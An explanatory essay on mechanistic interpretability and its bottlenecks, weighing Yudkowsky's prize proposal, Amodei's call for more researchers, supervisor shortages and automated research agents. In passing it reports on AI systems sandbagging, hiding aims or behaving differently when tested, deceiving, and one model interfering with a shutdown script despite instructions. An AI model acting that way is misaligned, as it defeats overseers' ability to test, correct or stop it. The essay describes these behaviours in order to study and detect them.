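# Talent and Funding for Mechanistic Interpretability Research

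## What interpretability researchers do, and what a bottleneck is

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. They usually call the field just interpretability. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplication and addition, that turns an input (such as a sentence) into an output (such as a likely next word). The best-known examples are large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Interpretability researchers disagree about what would speed up their work, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of what the work involves.

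### Why the builders of a language model cannot explain its answers

A language model learns to answer questions through training, not from rules that people write. Developers choose how the network's calculations are arranged and give it arbitrary starting numbers. A program then feeds the network text, compares its output with the right one, and adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. In Yascha Mounk's interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, describes this process as strengthening connections after right answers and weakening them after wrong ones, billions of times. The resulting numbers, called parameters or weights, determine what the network does. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that Meta released for anyone to download, has about eight billion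 of them.

The numbers in older programs were easier to interpret. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could have said exactly what each of its numbers meant, including those it produced as it ran. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw this contrast in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers of a trained network need to design only the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

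Those mechanisms can be strange. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and carry, but the network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which re-express numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

Researchers can record the signals inside a model that anyone can download, but working out what those signals mean is difficult. Bau points out that a neuroscientist may need five years to look at a handful of living neurons, while a computer scientist can record billions of signals from an artificial network in a few minutes.

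### What researchers look at

The signals are activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes one input. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct computes them in 32 layers, one after another. Each layer contains 14,336 units called neurons, and each neuron has a single activation.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, not to one each as early researchers hoped, so researchers now look for features, which are patterns in the activations that they claim stand for something, such as a date or a programming language. One popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network. Researchers train it to rewrite activations as a long list of candidate features, with only a few active at once, and then to rebuild the original activations from that list. A circuit is a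 set of connected parts that a researcher claims carries out one task. Both definitions include the word "claim" because the field has no settled account of what a feature is.

Once researchers have found a candidate, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from the activations. They can also make an intervention, changing or removing activations or parts of the network and observing the effect on the output. Both are necessary because activations can contain information that doesn't affect the output. Bau reduces the subject to two questions about a network: "what does it know, and what does it use?"

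Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, asked both questions about numbers. They fed the numbers up to 2,000 into an earlier Llama model, Llama 3 8B, and trained probes to read off each digit. Each probe had to place its digit on a circle, like an hour on a ten-hour clock, with digit t at the point (cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10). The probes recovered all the digits of numbers they had not seen in training 91 per cent of the time, averaged over most of the layers. A similar probe for the value of the whole number succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

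To find out whether the model used the digits that could be read from it, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and flipped one digit to the opposite side of its circle partway through the computation. That should add 5 to the digit, dropping any carry, so flipping the 7 should turn 375 into 325. The model's output was exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and close to it in about half, whereas swapping in a random number would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time. The model evidently makes some use of these digits, but the edit usually missed its exact target, and Levy and Geva allow that the model may also represent the number in other ways.

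### One finding from start to end

In 2024, people online noticed that chatbots wrongly answered yes when asked whether 9.9 is less than 9.11. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, used the question to demonstrate a tool it had built for looking inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The tool depended on labels that Transluce had prepared beforehand, and *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains how they were made. The researchers ran a large body of chat conversations and web text through the model and kept the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly. A second language model read 10 to 20 of these excerpts and proposed a description in English, repeating this 25 times for each neuron. A third model then used each description alone to predict how active the neuron would be on new text, and the description that gave the best predictions became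 the label. The researchers labelled all 458,752 neurons this way for about 4.6 cents each, or roughly $21,000 in total. The correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people.

Yudkowsky saw the demonstration and recounts it in If Anyone Builds It. The researchers asked the model which is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, and it answered 9.11. They then read the labels of the units that were most active, especially on the word "bigger". Some of the strongest were labeled as relating to the September 11 attacks, dates in general, or Bible verses. This suggested that the model was processing the numbers as dates or verses, which would put 9.11 later, because September 11 comes after September 9 and verse 9:11 comes after 9:9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses and asked again, the model gave the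 right answer.

Yudkowsky, who is rarely pleased with the state of the field, praised the work because he had never before seen anyone find an influence inside a language model and remove it to correct a mistake. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce presented the same puzzle, with 9.8 in place of 9.9, in *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that December. The public can now use comparable tools through Neuronpedia (2026), an open source platform for tracing circuits, steering models by changing their activations, and translating activations into text.

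The intervention is good evidence that the suppressed units contributed to the error, but weaker evidence for the explanation involving dates and verses. Each label summarises the texts on which a unit is *most* active, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a unit may influence an answer at lower levels of activity, which its label might not describe. A neuron with a September 11 label could have a different function when the text contains decimals. The demonstration also did not trace the steps from those units to the word "bigger" in the answer, so it did not produce a circuit.

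Other explanations fit the same mistake. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to tokenization, which splits text into pieces before a model processes it. The number 9.11 often becomes "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9", so a model that compares the last pieces would rank 9.11 as larger. The digit-by-digit representations described by Levy and Geva might also contribute, though they tested only whole numbers. A model could rank 11 above 9 because it reads the numbers as dates, reads them as verses, or compares their last tokens, so the wrong answer alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

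There is little evidence to decide between these explanations. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked the same Llama model to compare 9.8 and 9.11, and reports that it failed every time when the prompt had a question-and-answer layout and succeeded every time with a plainer one. He could fix the failure by copying part of the computation in layer 10 from a successful run. If these results are right, tokenization cannot be the whole cause, because changing the layout should not change how the digits are split into tokens. Tokenization also would not explain his report that the model compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly. But the paper is hard to rely on. Sandoval claims that the fix works on 80 per cent of the pairs he tested, while his own table shows the error on two of five pairs and a successful fix on one of those two. He also gives a working prompt in the appendix that has the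 same layout he lists as failing in the main text.

Yudkowsky's broader reservation was that the demonstration brought nobody closer to knowing how a language model can hold a conversation. He also argued that anyone could have fixed the same mistake in moments if it had been in a five-line program.

### Why AI safety researchers want such findings

People mostly test AI systems by giving them inputs and judging the outputs. Sharkey and colleagues list behaviours that this kind of test may miss. A model may sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation to hide an ability, or it may tailor its answers to what the user already believes. A system with a hidden aim could behave well whenever it detected a test, so its results would look the same as those of a system without that aim.

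Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text helps, but Bau calls it another output of the network and "not the full story". Developers train models to avoid offensive or biased text, and this training can remove signs of a bad motive from the written reasoning without removing the motive.

Inspecting activations might reveal what the text leaves out, and even a crude inspection could be useful. Sharkey and colleagues concede that researchers may struggle to tell a feature that only recognises deception (in a novel, for instance) from a mechanism that causes the model to deceive. A monitor that flagged both would still catch the deceiving model, but it would also raise some false alarms.

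In the decimal example, everyone could see that the intervention had worked because everyone knows that 9.9 is bigger. A researcher who suppresses a supposed "deception" feature has no such answer to compare with, and a model that stops showing signs of deception may still be deceiving. Much in this field therefore depends on how researchers test their findings. Yudkowsky and Soares, who admire interpretability research, also warn that even being able to read what goes on inside an AI does not automatically let anyone change it to their liking.

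### What a bottleneck is

A bottleneck is the input that would add most to progress if a field had a little more of it. Suppose every interpretability project needs researchers to carry it out, a supervisor to choose the problem and judge the work, and computing power to run the experiments. A field has 20 researchers who can carry out 40 projects a year between them, two supervisors who can oversee 20, and enough computing power for 30. It finishes only 20 projects a year because its supervisors can't oversee more, so supervision is the bottleneck.

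| Change | Researchers could carry out | Supervisors could oversee | Computers could support | Projects finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Twice the researchers | 80 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Twice the computing power | 40 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Twice the supervisors | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Doubling the number of researchers doesn't raise output here, however talented they are. Doubling the number of supervisors raises it by half, from 20 projects to 30. It doesn't reach 40 because computing power becomes the bottleneck.

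In practice, one input can partly make up for a shortage of another. A gifted newcomer can make some progress without a supervisor, and plentiful computing power can save a researcher's time, so extra researchers would usually add something even when another input is scarce. A funder with a million dollars also wants to know what the money will buy and how soon, since training a supervisor, for example, takes years.

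The example also counts projects, not all of which lead to discoveries. If one project in four produces a finding that survives checking, 20 projects yield five such findings. If better methods raised the share to one in two, 20 projects would yield ten, with no extra people or machines.

People who disagree about how to speed up interpretability are in effect disagreeing about which of these numbers to raise. Some say the field has too few researchers and too little money, and that large prizes could attract physicists because outsiders can check the field's results. Others say it already attracts more newcomers than its experienced supervisors can guide. Still others say its methods do not yet work well enough for more people to make much difference.

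## The case for large prizes to bring physicists into the field

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superhuman AI, thinks money could do a lot for interpretability. In the March 2023 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, he suggested offering a billion dollars in prizes, in the hope of attracting young physicists who would otherwise join hedge funds or work on string theory.

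### The argument for prizes

Yudkowsky's argument depends on a contrast between interpretability and most other alignment research, which is the attempt to make very capable AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Funders cannot tell good alignment research from bad, so most of the money they give to it buys nonsense.
2. In interpretability, people can tell whether somebody has made a discovery.
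3. A prize pays for a result after someone achieves it. A funder who can recognise discoveries can therefore pay for them without picking the right researchers in advance.
4. Many able young physicists go to hedge funds or into string theory, and enough money could move some of them.
5. A billion dollars in prizes could therefore bring physicists into interpretability and pay mostly for real discoveries.

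Nobody can test a proposal for controlling an AI system more capable than any that exists, so a funder of alignment research has to judge it by how plausible it sounds and how well known its author is. In interpretability, a researcher who claims to have found the units that make a chatbot rank 9.11 above 9.9 can suppress them while others see whether the answer changes. Interpretability researchers disagree about how many of their findings can be checked this way. If nobody can check a finding, a prize judge is no better placed to assess it than the funder is to assess an alignment proposal.

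Prizes also shift the risk from the funder to the researcher, so they have to be large. Suppose an attempt at a $5 million prize takes a physicist two years and has a one in ten chance of success. The attempt pays an average of $250,000 a year, but nine times in ten it pays nothing, and few young people can afford two years without a salary. A billion dollars would fund 200 such prizes, and at those odds it would take about 2,000 attempts to win them all.

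The case for recruiting physicists has to rest on their ability and their training in mathematics and experiment, because the physics of computer chips does little to explain what a language model is thinking. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the similar example of a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Quantum fields govern everything in it, but a person who asks how it works wants to hear about the gears.

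### The advice to a foundation

Yudkowsky had recommended spending the same sum long before the podcast. He and Soares recall telling a major philanthropic foundation, about a decade before their 2025 book, that it should spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could figure out how. The foundation didn't, and the two men say they would still give the same advice.

Yudkowsky and Soares thought outsiders could expand interpretability much more easily than the two men's own line of research. They argued that proven researchers could move into the field and do good work if someone paid them enough, and that a grantmaker could more easily tell whether they had. These researchers would also have credentials that a foundation's staff could recognise, so the foundation would avoid the problem of "giving money to weirdos". In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, a person who has spent a lifetime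 on strange problems tends to lose grants to people who have learned to look just unusual enough to make an official feel daring. They admit this theory is "from the outside". They have received more philanthropic money than many applicants, though far less than the same funders spent helping to create AI companies such as OpenAI.

Yudkowsky and Soares were recommending work other than their own, which counts in favour of their advice. But nobody followed it, so it provides no evidence about what the money would have achieved.

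The foundation plan would also have funded established researchers with good credentials, whereas prizes would be open to anyone, including newcomers without credentials. Prizes require more certainty, however. A foundation choosing among grant applicants benefits if interpretability is merely easier to judge than other alignment research, but a prize judge has to decide whether a particular claim is right, perhaps with millions of dollars at stake.

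Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1 per cent as many people as the work of making AI more capable, and about 0.01 per cent as much funding. If so, it had about a tenth as much money per person. Training a large model takes far more computing power than many interpretability projects need, so this gap does not necessarily show that interpretability is shorter of money than of people.

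### How far the money would go

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yudkowsky said that newcomers who become alarmed about AI and rush in to help get nowhere. He also guessed that it might take half of today's physicists 30 to 40 years to work out what happens inside neural networks.

Whether the remark about newcomers conflicts with a plan to recruit more of them depends on why alarmed newcomers fail. If they fail because nobody can show them when they are wrong, a field with checkable results would correct them. But if they fail because they choose poor problems, a prize helps only when its sponsor has chosen good ones.

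Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that by 2025 interpretability had made between 1/5,000th and 1/50th of the progress it needs to deal with AI's major problems. Neither figure comes from a calculation, but even if the field had made 1/50th of that progress in ten years, it would need another 490 years at the same pace. To finish in ten, it would have to work 49 times as fast. The amount of progress needed is also growing, because each new generation of models is usually much more complex than the last, and Yudkowsky and Soares find it hard to see interpretability catching up at its current pace.

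Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the slow progress only partly to a lack of money. They point out that neuroscientists understand brains better than AI researchers understand language models, even though neuroscientists can't record every neuron. Neuroscience is much older and has received far more funding, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the comparison also shows that interpretability is hard. A billion dollars would make up for some of the missing funding, but it wouldn't make the subject easier.

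Leading figures in interpretability agree that the field has a long way to go. In a 2023 briefing to the US president, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of seeing how AI systems reason. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate, later conceded under questioning that it was untrue.

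Yudkowsky and Soares warn that reading an AI's mind does not align it, so they expect even successful interpretability to help enormously with alignment but not fully solve it.

### Dario Amodei's case for more people

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argued for a larger effort in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He was much more hopeful than Yudkowsky, and wrote that he would bet strongly on the field producing an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years. Such a scan could reliably find problems in even very advanced models, including tendencies to lie or seek power.

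He worried that such models might arrive first. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, at least three years before the scan. Limits on chip exports to China might give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and they could use part of it to wait for interpretability to improve. If his earliest dates were right, that wait would still be too short, so the research would also have to speed up. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

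Amodei based his optimism on recent results. Using sparse autoencoders, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. But he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most about 3 per cent of them. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, though he expected a model to contain millions.

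He also described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is better evidence of practical use than a count of features, because the organisers knew the right answer. It doesn't show how much the tools added, since a team could also look for the flaw by other means.

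Amodei agreed that seeing a problem is different from fixing it. A doctor uses an MRI scan to diagnose a disease, prescribes a drug, and scans again to see whether the treatment is working. He wanted developers to use interpretability in the same way, as a check on models trained by other methods. He warned against training a model directly on what the tools reveal, because the tools would then no longer provide an independent check.

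He urged other AI companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to put more resources into interpretability research. He thought it suited academics and independent researchers because they could study many parts of it without huge computing power. He also invited scientists from other fields, especially neuroscientists, who could apply some of the findings in their own work, but he did not single out physicists.

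Amodei did not propose prizes either. He hoped that commercial competition would bring in some of the money, and he said Anthropic would try to profit from interpretability in industries where customers value explanations. Mortgage lenders, for example, may have a legal duty to explain their decisions. He wrote that rivals who did not want Anthropic to gain this advantage should invest more themselves. But customers would pay for explanations that met their own needs, which might not include finding out whether a model was deceiving its developers.

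Money would not remove every obstacle he described. He complained of cultural resistance in universities. He was also concerned by reports, which he qualified with "if true", that the organisers of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had rejected a very popular interpretability workshop on what seemed to be a pretext. However large the prize, a young academic might reasonably hesitate to enter a field that senior colleagues looked down on.

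Amodei knows more than most people about what these tools can do inside an AI company. He also has a stake in this research, because Anthropic builds the models that make it urgent, and he used the essay to advertise jobs on the company's interpretability team.

### Amodei's later statements

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) still supported interpretability in January 2026, but listed it as the second of four defences against AI systems that act on dangerous aims of their own. The others were better training, monitoring of models in use, and coordination between companies and governments. Anthropic had begun using interpretability to audit new models before release, looking for signs of deception and for models that behave differently when being tested. Amodei argued that, in principle, looking inside a model could let people work out what it would do in a situation they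 couldn't test.

Amodei then changed his mind about slowing AI down. In 2025 he was sceptical that companies could do so, and compared resisting the market to stopping a freight train with a toe. In September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Mint's summary of the essay, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, includes interpretability among the areas that would receive more resources. By November he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. A slower pace would give interpretability more time even if nobody new joined the field.

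Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully, but over the past year has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers can learn less from reading their written reasoning. Another is that the team has had to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and computer systems.

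Anthropic now puts less emphasis on long-term work, which fits its 2027 goal because a tool can detect a problem without explaining the whole network. Outside researchers could use prize money to continue that work. But if near-term detection matters more, a prize for complete explanations would direct them to the less urgent task.

### What should happen if the money came

If Yudkowsky is right, large prizes should draw a noticeable number of physicists out of finance and string theory. Their entries should include discoveries that other researchers can confirm, and judges should mostly agree on the winners. The same sum spent on other alignment research should produce many papers and little agreement about which are good.

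The newcomers would also have little supervision. In the imaginary field with 20 researchers and two supervisors, doubling the number of researchers added no finished projects. Prizes could do better only if physicists can choose good problems and recognise their own mistakes, or if the prize rules reduce the need for these skills.

Amodei's argument implies that more people and money would bring the "MRI for AI" forward from 2030–2035. This will be hard to test, because nobody can observe when it would have arrived without the extra people and money. Anthropic's 2027 goal can be checked, but meeting it would not show whether prizes work, because the company relies on salaried staff.

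Yudkowsky's argument would be weaker if physicists ignored the money, or if they came in large numbers and won prizes for findings that later turned out to be false. Slow progress after the prizes began would not prove him wrong, because his estimates allow for decades of work.

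## The case that experienced supervisors are scarcer than money

People who run fellowships and training programmes in AI safety tend to worry more about finding supervisors than about money. They see many able beginners and too few experienced researchers to guide them. Each supervisor can take on only a few people at once before the guidance gets worse. If the people running these programmes are right, spending money to attract more beginners will mostly increase the number waiting for a supervisor.

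### What a supervisor adds

A beginner can learn the tools of interpretability without much help, because much of the software and many of the models are free to download. It is harder to learn which questions are worth six months of work, or when to distrust a good result. In the 9.11 example, a beginner might stop once suppressing the date units corrected the answer. An experienced colleague would ask whether suppressing the same number of unrelated units corrected it too.

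Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described a case of this kind in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. A language model working on maths problems had interfered with a script that would shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Nanda thought this might be a real sign of danger. His team started with the simplest method available, reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about whether its user cared more about the maths or the shutdown. When the team added a line to the prompt explaining that the shutdown mattered more, the model stopped interfering. A beginner might have spent months studying the same question with a new sparse autoencoder.

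The story also shows the limits of experience. Nanda's manager had thought the project was boring all along, and Nanda admitted the manager was right. Nanda also said that anyone could do this kind of research on an open model outside a big lab, so a careful newcomer doesn't always need a mentor.

Wiblin says interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in the five years before the interview. Only a handful of people can therefore have five years' experience in the field, however much money it has now. Researchers who arrive from neighbouring fields bring skills from their earlier work, but they still have to learn which interpretability results tend to turn out to be wrong.

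### What employers say about hiring

The best source on the shortage is a 2026 report by MATS Research, an organisation that trains people for careers in AI safety. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for the report in the last quarter of 2025. They worked at AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety organisations, think tanks, and government and funding bodies. Most of the questions were about technical research.

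Many of them said that talented juniors were entering the field, but organisations had too few senior people to develop them, even where funding existed. Growing too quickly risked overwhelming those senior people, so employers became extremely selective and looked for people who could set their own research agenda and contribute straight away. A junior researcher who needs a year of guidance to reach that level has trouble finding anyone to provide it.

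The shortage also affects how employers choose candidates, because a bad hire wastes scarce supervision. They rely on the word of a colleague who has worked with the candidate and whose standards they know. They put little weight on ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". A fellowship helps because a researcher they know observes the candidate for a few months. Yet employers told MATS Research that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Some would prefer four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but produce less research.

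These are one interviewer's impressions, and the report is, in its own words, "not a quantitative study". It has no count of junior applicants and no estimate of how many juniors a senior researcher can supervise before quality drops. It also covers AI safety in general, so the shortage in interpretability could be more or less severe. MATS Research has an interest in the answer, because it runs fellowships of the kind the report recommends and asks for donations at the end. But an organisation that trains juniors gains little by announcing that employers cannot absorb them.

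The interviews also revealed that some larger organisations were an exception. They had enough senior staff to take on more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them. A bigger budget might have helped, or more flexible hiring rules might have been enough.

The shortage of senior researchers is also partly tied to a shortage of money. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a foundation to pay proven researchers to move into interpretability, and some of them would have already known how to run a research group. The field-builders' argument is therefore much weaker against that plan than against prizes aimed at young physicists, who would need supervisors and could not yet supervise others.

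### How fast supervisors can multiply

Suppose, for illustration, that interpretability has 100 supervisors with three trainees each, and that 30 per cent of trainees become supervisors after two years of training. After two years, 90 of the 300 trainees would have become supervisors, bringing the total to 190.

If each supervisor has *k* trainees and a share *p* of them become supervisors, the number of supervisors grows by a factor of 1 + *kp* each training period. Here the factor is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 every two years, or growth of about 38 per cent a year. The table shows the effect of changing one or two assumptions at a time.

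| Change | Growth per year | Supervisors after six years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 686 |
| Ten times as many applicants for the same places | 38% | 686 |
| 50 experienced researchers join at the start | 38% | 1,029 |
| Four trainees each, 30% still become supervisors | 48% | 1,065 |
| Four trainees each, but only 20% become supervisors | 34% | 583 |
| A fifth of supervisors leave every two years, once their trainees finish | 30% | 491 |
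| Training takes 18 months | 53% | 1,303 |

Extra applicants make no difference in this example, because there are still only 300 places. In practice they would help a little, because supervisors could choose better trainees, and more of those trainees might become supervisors. But employers already turn away people they think are promising, which suggests that more applicants would not help them much.

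Money can do more to change the other figures in the table. It can hire experienced researchers from other fields, which raises the starting number of supervisors but not the growth rate. Salaries can keep supervisors from leaving and trainees from moving into other work. A funder can also pay for managers and engineers, so that supervisors spend less time on administration and can each take a fourth trainee. The extra trainee helps only if the guidance stays good. If the success rate falls to 20 per cent, the field ends up with fewer supervisors than if each had taken only three trainees.

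Shortening training has the largest effect of the changes shown, but it is also the change that money can do least to bring about. People develop judgement partly by seeing projects succeed and fail, and projects can't be rushed.

At 38 per cent growth a year, the field would have almost 25 times as many supervisors in ten years. But Amodei thought in 2025 that extremely capable AI could exist within one or two years, and the number of supervisors would not double in two years. On Yudkowsky and Soares's more optimistic guess, interpretability research would have to move 49 times as fast to finish within a decade. The number of supervisors would take about 12 years to grow 49-fold.

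### Automated researchers against 28 humans

This argument assumes that people do the research. If AI systems could do it, the field could add thousands of workers without training any of them, and it might also need fewer supervisors.

Anthropic has the most impressive evidence so far. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). An agent is a language model that can act over many steps, such as by searching the web, writing code and running experiments.

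For each behaviour, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the small model, and described it in a short paper. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour, received a score, and posted the result where the other four could build on it.

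A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. If a model behaved well 40 per cent of the time before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each behaviour so that a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve on even one of them. They also threw out methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

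For comparison, 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and had published on one of the behaviours, spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about $130, not counting the machines that trained the models, while a human idea that took the full eight hours would cost $1,200.

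Chen and colleagues also started 30 fresh runs from a human idea and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, and the team concluded that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on this kind of problem.

The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the Claude agents tried about 150 methods for most of the behaviours. Anthropic therefore treats the result more as evidence for a division of labour, in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them, than as a direct comparison. Its headline figures for deception also favour Claude, because they compare the agents' best methods, which closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, with the average of six human ideas, which closed 20 per cent. Claude's best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

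Having only one attempt probably hurt the humans a good deal. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact. A researcher who learned that a method had damaged the model's mathematics might have fixed the method the next day. A version of the paper with a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describes the human methods as "one-shot" in its abstract.

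The agents also had more guidance than the comparison of starting ideas suggests. Every run began with published literature written by experienced people. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' proposals used one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey for sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29 to 21 per cent, though they ran each condition only once. An experienced researcher had also, in effect, supervised the agents beforehand by choosing the tests. That choice mattered because agents that optimised a single test found methods that did not carry over to others.

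Similar results exist for other problems where a score measures progress. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its agents had outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduces sycophancy and political bias in language models with little human help.

### When there is no score to chase

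Most research has no numerical score to measure success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research. They gave an agent the questions from two research groups' unpublished papers, then asked members of each group to review what it wrote. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent could not look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problems.

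One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. Each agent, again Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, a $3,000 budget for running itself, and access to powerful computers.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault without help. This surprised most of the project's 11 collaborators, 9 of whom had predicted the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. This work impressed the reviewers, who noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

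They still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested good ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, got disappointing results, and gave up too early. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from the model's internal workings, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their money unspent.

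A good supervisor would have caught most of this in a weekly meeting. The agents had something like a supervisor in the AI reviewers they could send drafts to, who raised many of the faults that the humans later found. But the reviews listed the fatal problems among many trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Still, neither paper was close to acceptance, and Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

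Agents using the same Claude model beat 28 researchers in one study but failed to produce an acceptable paper in the other. The obvious difference is that in the first study, Chen and colleagues told their agents after every attempt how well they were doing. The agents in the second study had to decide for themselves whether an idea had failed or they had tested it badly.

### Agents that do interpretability

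Interpretability research falls somewhere between these cases. A researcher can run an intervention and measure its effect, but someone has to decide which intervention would distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 small networks whose circuits the researchers already knew. To make such a network, researchers write a short program, convert it into a network, and retrain that network to look more like an ordinary one while keeping the same working parts. One program computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". In its network, one part marks each "x" and another averages the marks. The agent received the circuit and had to explain what each part did by observing it, forming a hypothesis, and testing the hypothesis with an intervention.

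The best agent chose the right general role, from five options, for 79 per cent of the parts. Always choosing the most common role would have scored 44 per cent. When agents had to work out the whole network's task, the best one succeeded 83 per cent of the time. They were worse at describing individual parts exactly, where the best average score was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but tended to go wrong afterwards by planning an incomplete test, writing code that crashed, or never settling the question. GPT-5.4, for example, planned the soundest tests, but only 52 per cent of its code ran without an error.

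The circuits had only about two parts on average, and the agents did not have to find them. Khan and colleagues also tried a larger circuit from Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of its 10 parts correctly, but the answer key for this circuit was other researchers' published analysis instead of a program.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found problems with that kind of answer key in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They compared an agent's explanations of six published circuits with human ones, and the agent at first looked competitive. They then found evidence that the model behind it, Claude Opus 4.1, remembered at least one of the published answers and could guess others from superficial clues. A simpler system that chose no experiments of its own did about as well as the agent.

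Some of the human answers also looked doubtful. Researchers had labelled one part of a small model as attending to the previous word or word-piece. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that this part gave the previous position the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that disagreed with the researchers' label might have been marked down for a correct answer.

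In a third test, *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), an agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text, and searched more than 131,000 features in a sparse autoencoder for the one that represented it best. A good feature for this concept should be active on Portuguese text but not on English sentences *about* Portuguese, and increasing it should push the model towards writing in Portuguese.

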